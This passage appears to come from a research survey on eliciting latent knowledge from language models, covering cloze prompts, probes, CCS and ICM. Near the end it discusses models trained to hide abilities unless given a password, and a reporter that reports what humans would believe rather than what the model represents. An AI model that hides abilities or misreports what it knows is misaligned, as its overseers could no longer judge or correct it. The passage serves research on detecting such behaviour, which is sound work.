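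The relation between places and continents shows both effects in a single prompt. In LAMA, 72.3% of these places are in Antarctica, and OptiPrompt also scores 72.3% on the random network. With the real BERT it scores 86.3%. On the 270 places in other continents, the hand-written template gets 3.0% right and OptiPrompt gets 50.7%. Some of these correct answers will be guesses, since there are so few continents, but OptiPrompt seems to bring out geography that the template missed. For places of birth, OptiPrompt does no better than the hand-written template, scoring 20.6% against 21.1%.

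Even the 8.7-point gain on hard facts may not all be recall. Zhong and colleagues caution that the training facts might predict some hard facts in ways their three models missed. In one of their examples, OptiPrompt correctly answered that Francis Hagerup worked in Oslo, while AutoPrompt answered "Copenhagen". BERT may have stored this fact, or it may have recognized a Norwegian surname and learned from the prompt to answer with a capital city. But some of the gain on easy facts may be recall, which this method can't detect.

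### Guesses built into hand-written templates

A hand-written template isn't fitted to training facts, but it can still make some answers likely for every subject. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a second set of Wikidata facts, WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations as T-REx but makes every answer within a relation equally common.

BERT-large's score fell from 30.4 on LAMA to 16.5 on WIKI-UNI, but its predictions hardly changed. Its five most frequent predictions for each relation made up 58% of its predictions on LAMA and 52% on WIKI-UNI, even though the five most common correct answers cover only 8% of the facts in WIKI-UNI. Cao and colleagues also masked the subject, leaving only prompts such as "____ was born in ____". For more than half of the relations, the model's predictions with and without the subject had a correlation above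 0.6.

The same bias explains some of the success of optimized prompts. On the relation for where someone worked, "[X] was born in ____" scores 40.3 and "[X] used to work in ____" only 11.0. The first template is about birthplace, but the places it leads the model to predict match LAMA's answers better. Cao and colleagues conclude that earlier scores measured how well a prompt fits the dataset's answers rather than how well a model retrieves facts.

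Their own results suggest this is slightly overstated. On WIKI-UNI, always giving the same answer could score at most 1.7, and BERT-large scored ten times that, so the subject must matter. Rarer answers may also explain part of the drop, since Petroni and colleagues found that BERT does better on objects that occur often in its training text.

A model can use the subject without knowing the fact. For example, an Italian-sounding name makes "Rome" a good guess for a birthplace. LAMA-UHN, a filtered version of LAMA, leaves out facts that such names give away. On its T-REx facts, Zhong and colleagues report scores of 21.8 for the hand-written templates, slightly below the 23.8 for always giving the most common answer, and 38.4 for OptiPrompt. *CoLAKE* (2020) reports that BERT's score on the Google-RE facts falls from 11.4 to 5.7 with this filtering. So a cloze score is strictly a lower bound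 on stored facts only if it excludes answers the model could have guessed.

### Learning a fact without learning to retrieve it

The other half of the lower-bound argument, that a model can store a fact and still answer wrongly, has better support. Nobody can be sure which real facts a model has stored, so Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught models made-up facts in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*.

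Their main experiments use Pythia-410M, a small generative model, and 2,000 fictional countries, each with a different capital. In the first stage, one copy of the model trained on 1,000 of the capitals only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." A second copy trained on the same capitals in five forms, including "Capital of A: B." and a question with its answer. In the second stage, both copies trained on identical text, which gave the other 1,000 capitals only as statements. The table shows how often each copy then produced the right capital for 300 of these second-stage countries. Only the first prompt has the wording of the training statements.

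| Prompt | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X is | 94.8% | 98.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

The copy trained only on statements had learned the new capitals as well as the other copy had, but it could produce hardly any of them after a colon. Even after training four times as long on the new capitals, it still scored zero on the list form, "- Capital of X:". Someone who tested it only with that prompt would conclude that it had learned nothing.

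The second copy's gain from the first stage was largely independent of the facts themselves. When Jang and colleagues used wrong capitals there, written in the form "Capital of A: B.", the model later got 63.9% of the new capitals right on the list form. When they used currencies instead of capitals, it got 90.0% right. The model had evidently learned how to answer after a colon and could apply this to facts it learned later.

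In a further experiment, Jang and colleagues located the problem inside the model. They took the hidden vector just before the answer in a successful prompt and put it in the same position in a failing prompt, at an early layer. This raised accuracy on the list form from zero to 96.3%. A vector from a prompt about a different country raised it to 95.1%, and a random vector of the same length had no effect. The other country's vector can't have supplied the right capital, so the model must already have stored it. This rules out the kind of objection that Zhong and colleagues raised against trained prompts. Guessing a common answer can't explain the result either, because each capital belongs to only one country.

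Jang and colleagues changed later retrieval without changing the training text. During the second stage, they shifted the same hidden vector towards the ones that other prompt forms produce, then removed the shift before the test. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4% to 94.3%. With random shifts, it was 10.0%.

This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can store a fact and still answer a question about it wrongly, but the conditions were artificial. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and learned each new fact from a single sentence pattern, whereas ordinary pre-training presents well-known facts in many wordings. The gap was also much smaller in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which got 60.3% right on the list form after training only on statements. Jang and colleagues expect that larger models and instruction tuning could change the effect.

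Wording still affects the scores of current models, though apparently less. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tests this with multiple-choice questions. In models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, paraphrasing only the wrong options lowered accuracy by about 12 to 13% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The paper also reports small but visible gaps in frontier models.

### Facts that a model almost never outputs

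For real facts, researchers can compare what a model outputs with what its internal states contain. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines knowledge of an answer as the share of pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher. Scores based on the probabilities the model gives to the words of each answer measure external knowledge, and scores from a probe trained on its internal states measure internal knowledge. Suppose there are one correct and four incorrect answers. If the word probabilities rank the correct answer above two of the four, external knowledge is 0.5. If the probe ranks it above all four, internal knowledge is 1. The difference, 0.5, is hidden knowledge.

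The models in the study consistently had some hidden knowledge, though the amount varied. In the extreme case, a probe could use a model's internal states to rank the correct answer perfectly, but the model was very unlikely to produce that answer even once in repeated attempts. Better sampling alone would not recover such a fact. But a probe learns from labelled examples, so it needs controls for the same reason a trained prompt does.

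In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) looked for weak traces of a fact in a model's output and measured how quickly the model learned the fact in fine-tuning. They used 800 medical terms, each with an identifier from a standard catalogue, such as HP:0001251 for "ataxia". Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the right identifier for only 2.8% of them. They then sampled 50 answers per term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of the term's identifier if at least one answer was correct. An identifier has seven digits and the catalogue has almost 19,000 entries, so the model is unlikely to guess the right one by chance.

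During fine-tuning with LoRA, the model took an average of 2.9 passes through the data to learn a term with latent knowledge and 11.4 to learn one without. Latent knowledge still predicted faster learning after the researchers accounted for how often the terms and identifiers appear in medical papers, and how many diseases the catalogue links to each term. After 20 passes, the model knew 98.4% of the terms with latent knowledge and 69.7% of the others. (The discussion in the paper gives 100% and 60%, which is harder to reconcile with the overall figure of 71.9%.)

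They also tested whether training on some identifiers helps the model recall others. They fine-tuned the model on 400 terms from a catalogue of gene functions and tested it on 379 others that it had initially got wrong. It got only 22 of these right at any point, and most of the 22 were terms with latent knowledge. Of the 43 gene terms the model knew at the start, it got 24 wrong at least once during training, so fine-tuning can also make a known fact harder to retrieve.

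These results suggest that the speed of learning is a useful clue to what a model had already stored, but that final accuracy is a weak one. The model learned most of the terms for which 50 attempts had shown no trace of the right identifier. Researchers who saw only its answers after fine-tuning could not have distinguished the facts it had already stored from those it learned during fine-tuning.

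## What a prompting gain implies for eliciting latent knowledge

When a cloze prompt makes a classifier more accurate than a head does, the model may have already been able to do the task and only needed the right prompt. But the gain can also have other causes, which predict different results, so looking for better prompts is not always enough to find out what a model contains.

### Four explanations for the same gain

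Suppose a prompted model reaches 90% accuracy after training on 32 labelled examples, and a classification head trained on the same examples reaches 75%. The prompted model may have had the ability before it saw any labels, or the labels may have taught it the task. The cloze format may have made the task easier to learn without bringing out anything the model could already do. The score may also come from a shortcut that happens to work on the test set.

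| Explanation | Accuracy before training | Effect of more labels | Most telling result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior ability | above chance, if the prompt is good | small after the first few | a few examples help even if their labels are random |
| The labels taught the task | at chance | accuracy keeps rising | random labels don't help |
| The format made learning easier | at chance | the head catches up | meaningless label words keep much of the gain |
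| A shortcut | either | ordinary accuracy rises | the model fails where the shortcut gives the wrong answer |

Several of these explanations can be true of one task. A model might already have part of an ability, learn the rest from labels, and learn it faster with a prompt. On film reviews, using "cat" and "dog" as the answer words kept about two-thirds of the prompt's gain, so easier learning must be part of the explanation. The entailment models that learned to answer "Yes" whenever two sentences shared the same words had excellent scores on ordinary tests.

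The simplest test is accuracy before training, because without labels there is nothing to learn from.

### What the untrained prompt could already do

Gao and colleagues ran their hand-written prompts on RoBERTa-large without further training. The table compares the results with those of the trained classifiers on eight tasks.

| Task | Always the commonest class | Prompt, untrained | Head, 16 per class | Prompt, 16 per class |
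|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.9 | 83.6 | 81.4 | 92.7 |
| MR | 50.0 | 80.8 | 76.9 | 87.0 |
| CR | 50.0 | 79.5 | 75.8 | 90.3 |
| SNLI | 33.8 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 77.2 |
| MNLI | 32.7 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 68.3 |
| RTE | 52.7 | 51.3 | 54.4 | 69.1 |
| Subj | 50.0 | 51.4 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| TREC | 18.8 | 32.0 | 88.8 | 84.8 |

On SST-2, prompting the model without fine-tuning beats a classification head trained on 32 labelled reviews. This is strong evidence that the model could already classify sentiment before training on those reviews. Gao and colleagues developed their method partly on SST-2, but the same prompt wording also beats the head on MR and CR.

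The score doesn't show how the model classifies the reviews. A model that had only learned that "dull" and "terrible" appear together would get many of them right. Training also improves the score, even here. The trained prompt scores 41.8 points higher than always guessing the most common class, and the untrained prompt achieves 32.7 points of that gain, or 78%. On SNLI, the untrained prompt achieves only 36% of the gain.

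Gao and colleagues take the untrained scores as a sign that RoBERTa encoded knowledge of the tasks in pre-training. That is reasonable for sentiment and, to a lesser degree, for SNLI and MNLI. On Subj, RTE, QNLI and CoLA, however, the untrained prompt scores within about two points of what always giving the most common answer would score.

The RTE results make it harder to infer latent knowledge from a prompting gain. The untrained prompt does slightly worse than guessing, yet after training on 32 examples, the prompt beats the classification head by almost 15 points. On STS-B, which measures similarity of meaning, the untrained prompt's correlation with human ratings is −3.2 out of 100, and after training the prompt leads by 17.5 points. So a large gain can appear even when the same prompt showed no ability before training. Either the model already had the ability and the untrained prompt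 did not elicit it, or the format mainly made the task easier to learn.

An untrained prompt can also underestimate what a model is able to distinguish. On Subj, a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, RoBERTa does poorly with the untrained prompt, but after training on 32 labeled examples it reaches about 91% with either the prompt or a classification head. The head starts from random weights, so RoBERTa's hidden vectors must have made the distinction easy to learn. The untrained prompt probably fails because it compares how likely "This is subjective" and "This is objective" are as continuations, and people rarely write either. Still, the 91% doesn't prove that RoBERTa already had a concept of subjectivity. The dataset takes its subjective sentences from film reviews and its objective ones from plot summaries, so a classifier may only have learned to tell reviews from plot summaries.

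A near-chance score can also come from a preference for one label word. A model that gives "Yes" a higher probability than "No" after almost any text will answer "Yes" nearly every time, even if the gap is wider when "Yes" is correct. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, corrected for this by moving the threshold until half of the answers were positive. This adjustment requires no labels but assumes that the classes are equally common. It raised zero-shot accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%, averaged over five models and ten datasets.

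### How little training is enough

The amount of training a model needs might show whether it already had the knowledge, even if its accuracy before training can't. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits how many of a model's parameters can change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

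At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 200 bytes. That is too little to store the arithmetic or reading ability a task requires, so most of that ability must have been in the other weights. But 200 bytes is enough to store a shortcut, such as "answer Yes if the words match", or the format of the answer.

Donoway and colleagues measure information directly. They record the model's loss on each example just before it trains on that example. In bits, this is the length of the message needed to tell the model the right label. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), is

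EDL = Σ_i (loss on example i before training on it) − n × (final loss on test examples)

where n is the number of training examples. In an invented case, two models start by guessing on film reviews, with a loss of 1 bit per review, and both have a test loss of 0.3 bits after 32 reviews. One drops to 0.3 after two reviews, so its EDL is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 bits. The other stays at 1 for 20 reviews before it drops, and its EDL is 14 bits. Their accuracy before and after training could be identical, but the second model had to absorb ten times as much.

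With random labels, the expected EDL is zero however thoroughly the model memorizes them, because memorizing doesn't lower the loss on new examples. Random labels are therefore a useful check on the measurement. When a task has many separate parts to learn, Donoway and colleagues expect each new example to contribute more than the last until the training set covers all the parts. That pattern would be a sign of teaching.

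*Bits That Count* applies the measure to real models. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and a single example was sometimes enough to elicit it. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

EDL would still be hard to use on the cloze gain because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, it depends on the training procedure. A new head has to learn information that existing label words already supply, so the same pre-trained model could have a low EDL with a prompt and a high one with a head, despite starting with the same knowledge. A fairer comparison would keep the format fixed and change the model, as in the controls for trained factual prompts that used a network with random weights.

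Another approach is to keep the examples but randomize their labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues did this in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, using Llama models that had received only pre-training. The randomly labelled examples closed 53 to 93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with many correctly labelled examples. When the task was to pick the more helpful and harmless of two replies, one example with a random label worked nearly as well as correct labels. The examples evidently showed the model what kind of question it was answering.

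Correct labels mattered more on other tasks. When the model judged solutions to school mathematics problems, its accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels and reached about 68% with correct ones. When it guessed the gender of a blog's author, it did worse with randomly labelled examples than with no examples.

Shrivastava and colleagues also compared fine-tuning on correct labels with methods that generate their own labels. With about 2,000 examples, the best of these methods nearly matched fine-tuning on correct labels. With about 30,000, models fine-tuned on correct labels improved by roughly another 10 points, while the other methods mostly brought no further improvement. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that the larger training runs probably taught the models something new.

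All these tests infer what a model already knew from how it learns. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) instead built models with known abilities that appeared only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring out those abilities without it. They found that fine-tuning was the most effective method. Putting worked examples in the prompt was moderately effective, and so was starting the model's reply for it, which had also helped in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. Adding a vector to the model's internal states was ineffective.

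When a model has been trained to hide an ability, a failed prompt misses an ability the model has. Such a model may differ, though, from one that has an ability but whose pre-training never favored using it.

Probes can find information that a prompt misses. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained linear probes to read from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, before it wrote a word, which outside capabilities a request called for. The probes got all three parts of the answer right for 94% of 920 requests. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to check whether a probe has merely learned from its labels. These tasks give each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. There is no reason for hidden states to represent such labels, so a probe that predicts them well has learned them itself.

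### Likely text and belief

Even if a model's word predictions pass all these tests, they only show how text like the prompt would probably continue. This limitation matters a great deal for facts but hardly at all for film reviews, where the right label is by definition what a person would say about the review.

The right prediction for the blank in "Lightning never strikes the same place ____" is "twice", because that is how the saying goes. The saying is false, but a meteorologist would fill in the same word. We therefore can't tell from the answer what either the meteorologist or the model would conclude from the evidence.

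TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark, collects questions that people often answer with a misconception. Burns and colleagues cite it in arguing that models give false answers because of their training objective. A model that imitates human text may repeat human errors, and one trained to write what people rate highly may make errors the raters can't detect. More capable models won't necessarily be more truthful, since neither objective rewards true answers where people are wrong.

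False text in a prompt can have a similar effect. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the zero-shot accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. Most of the other models they tested were robust to this change.

Better questions and more labels don't obviously solve the problem. In their security-camera example, Christiano and colleagues imagine using human-labeled cases to train a "reporter" that answers questions from the predictive model's internal states. The reporter might translate what the model represents, including any tampering with the camera, or it might work out what a person watching the video would believe and report that instead.

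Both reporters give the same answers whenever the person is right. They differ only when the camera fools the person, and the person's wrong label then favours the reporter that imitates human belief. Training on human labels therefore can't guarantee the reporter that people want. A cloze prompt has a simpler form of the same weakness, because it draws on pre-training text written by people who make the same mistakes.

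### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns and colleagues tried to avoid relying on either human labels or which text is likely. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), trains a probe to find a feature of the model's internal states that behaves as truth should, in that a statement and its negation get opposite values.

The method turns each question into a pair such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and runs the model on both. It takes the hidden vector at the end of each version and subtracts the average vector of all the versions ending in the same word. Otherwise the probe could simply detect whether the text ended in "Yes" or "No". A linear probe then converts each vector into a probability that the statement is true, and training minimizes

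loss = [p_yes − (1 − p_no)]² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes hedging. If the probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it outputs 0.5 for both, the first term is zero but the second is 0.25.

The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the better one, which can only raise the reported accuracy.

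| Model | Zero-shot, corrected threshold | CCS | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

CCS beats the models' own answers by four points on average, but by less than two if T5 is excluded. The last column shows that the hidden vectors contained much more usable information than either method recovered, although some of the accuracy of the probe in that column may come from its training labels.

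When misleading prompts containing wrongly answered questions lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy by 9.5 points, the CCS probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. In that case, the model's internal states still separated right answers from wrong ones.

### What an unsupervised probe finds

Features other than truth can also be consistent under negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes/no feature of the questions can achieve a perfect CCS loss.

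The proof uses an arbitrary feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. If it does, the probe outputs p_yes = 1 and p_no = 0, and if it doesn't, the probe outputs the reverse. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are 0. A linear probe may not be able to express this particular feature, and training may not find it, but low loss alone can't distinguish truth from other features. The outcome depends on which feature is easiest to find in the model's hidden vectors.

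Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a generative model with 70 billion parameters. They randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods then did no better than chance on sentiment. The simpler methods identified the added word instead, as did many of the 50 CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights.

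A second experiment is closer to the reporter problem. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, gave her randomly chosen opinion of the review, and asked "What do you think?" The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A plot of the hidden vectors still showed a smaller separation by sentiment within each opinion group, so the information was there but less prominent. An instruction-tuned version of T5 gave an equally clear result only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically.

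In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's general attitude without stating her opinion of each text. Almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion of texts about companies. Representing what the people in a text believe is useful for predicting the text, and Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to confuse such beliefs with the model's own knowledge too.

The result with misleading prompts still holds, but these findings make it less general. The false answers came before every question, whereas Alice's opinion varied from one review to the next, so the method could find a competing pattern.

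They also cast doubt on the explanation for why CCS works when it does. A method that looks only for the direction in which the paired vectors differ most is about 97 to 98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments, so the consistency rule adds little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly explains that subtracting the averages removes the most salient difference, between "Yes" and "No", but the next most salient difference may not be knowledge. It proposes grouping similar pairs and subtracting the averages within each group.

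### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for labels instead of a direction in the hidden states. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for the set of labels that a pre-trained model finds easiest to predict from one another. For labels y_i on texts x_i, the score is

U = α × Σ_i log p(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled texts) − number of contradictions

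where α sets the balance between the two parts. Without the second part, calling everything "True" could score well, because such labels are easy to predict. The contradictions come from simple rules, for instance that two different answers to one mathematics problem can't both be right.

The search starts with random labels on about eight examples. At each step it picks an example, puts the others in the prompt with their current labels, and chooses the label to which the model assigns the highest probability. It then repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises and occasionally keeps one that lowers U, though less often as the search goes on. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

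The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models fine-tuned on labels from different sources. The reference labels are the benchmark's correct answers, except on Alpaca, where each is one human annotator's judgement.

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (is a solution to a mathematics problem correct?) | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA (is an answer correct?) | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
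| Alpaca (which reply is more helpful and harmless?) | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Blogs (which of two authors is a man?) | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

On the blogs, five human annotators scored only about 60%. The model must have picked up cues in pre-training that the annotators missed, and ICM got it to use them without any correct labels. This is what elicitation is supposed to achieve when human supervision is weaker than the model. Wen and colleagues describe their approach as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization, which trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels in the hope that it will outperform them, though ICM doesn't use even weak labels.

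They also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

To find the limits of ICM, Wen and colleagues made up a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance. Llama can surely tell whether a poem contains the word "sun", but mentioning the sun is not part of the usual idea of a good poem. Nothing in ICM's input indicated this criterion, which a few labels could have conveyed.

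In another control, the researchers made labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors, and models learned less from them. ICM's errors apparently agree with the model's own concept of the task. That helps if the concept is roughly right, but a mistaken concept would produce errors that look consistent.

### Does coherence explain the results?

Shrivastava and colleagues questioned whether the search contributes much. They repeatedly fed a model's own predictions back into its prompt as examples and made the labels obey the same rules against contradiction. Fine-tuning on these labels closed 91 to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on correct labels. Their method takes far less computing than ICM, which has to re-examine all the labelled examples at every step.

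They also had trouble reproducing ICM with its official code, though Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were correct. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. A user without correct labels wouldn't know to stop at the peak.

A more specific flaw in the TruthfulQA result is that the 90.9% is not fully unsupervised. The consistency rule there requires two answers to receive the same label exactly when their correct labels match. The method isn't given which group of answers is true, but the grouping comes from the answer key. If a question has four false answers and the model easily recognizes one as false, the rule labels the other three false as well.

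Prompt formatting also made the baseline look weaker. The original prompts ended in a space, after which Llama tends to predict numbers instead of words. Removing the space raised accuracy slightly for zero-shot prompts and more for prompts with random labels. Wen and colleagues say the benchmarks may have been in Llama's pre-training data, which they can't check. However, they say the data used to train the assistant was not in Claude's training data.

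Labels that are easy to predict from one another are not necessarily true. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that methods of this type succeed when the pre-trained model already closely approximates the process that generates the data. That condition is plausible for school mathematics, where correct reasoning is common in text, and least plausible for topics on which most of what people have written is wrong.

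Human values make the difference between coherence and truth easy to see. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used a coherence search to capture differing human perspectives. The search's labels worked as well as human labels, averaged over six models and four datasets. But two people who disagree about politics can each have a coherent set of opinions, so coherence alone can't decide between them. The search could also return a false belief if it is equally coherent.

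### When truth is not the most salient feature

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with features other than truth that a method could pick up instead. They tested prompting methods and probes, including CCS, and used the repeated-prediction method from the earlier study in place of ICM. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization by training a probe on labels from an easy task (comparing numbers) and applying it to a harder one.

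In one test, each mathematics problem had a right and a wrong solution, and a character in the prompt agreed with one of them at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points. Most lost under five points when one of the solutions had extra punctuation, and under two with a change of tense. The character's agreement probably lowered scores more because it is more prominent in the model's internal states, which fits the results with Alice.

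A more natural test used political statements from a fact-checking website, where truth and political leaning are uncorrelated. When the prompt was about political leaning, the outputs of every method mostly matched the statements' leaning. When the prompt was about accuracy, the outputs of every method except one kind of probe ensemble still matched political leaning more than accuracy. Even a prompt that specifies the question exactly can therefore fail to determine what a method extracts.

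The methods also did not indicate when a question had no factual answer. On a mixture of mathematics solutions and political value judgements, their confidence was about as high on the value judgements as on the mathematics. *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, a summary of the study, reports that the repeated-prediction method ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

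Training a probe on labels from an easy task, comparing numbers, helped in one setting. There, methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones, with training data that was almost all safe. With Llama 3.1 70B, the number-comparison probe ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, and no other method exceeded 75%. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the figure was only 67%. Training on number comparisons also did not protect against the political leaning of the fact-checked statements.

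The study leaves out methods that fine-tune the model, including ICM, and some of its mixtures are artificial. But people would most want to elicit latent knowledge on questions they can't answer themselves, such as whether an AI system is breaking the law in ways nobody would notice. On such questions, a probe that had learned political leaning or a character's opinion could look just like one that had learned the truth, because nobody would have the labels to tell them apart.
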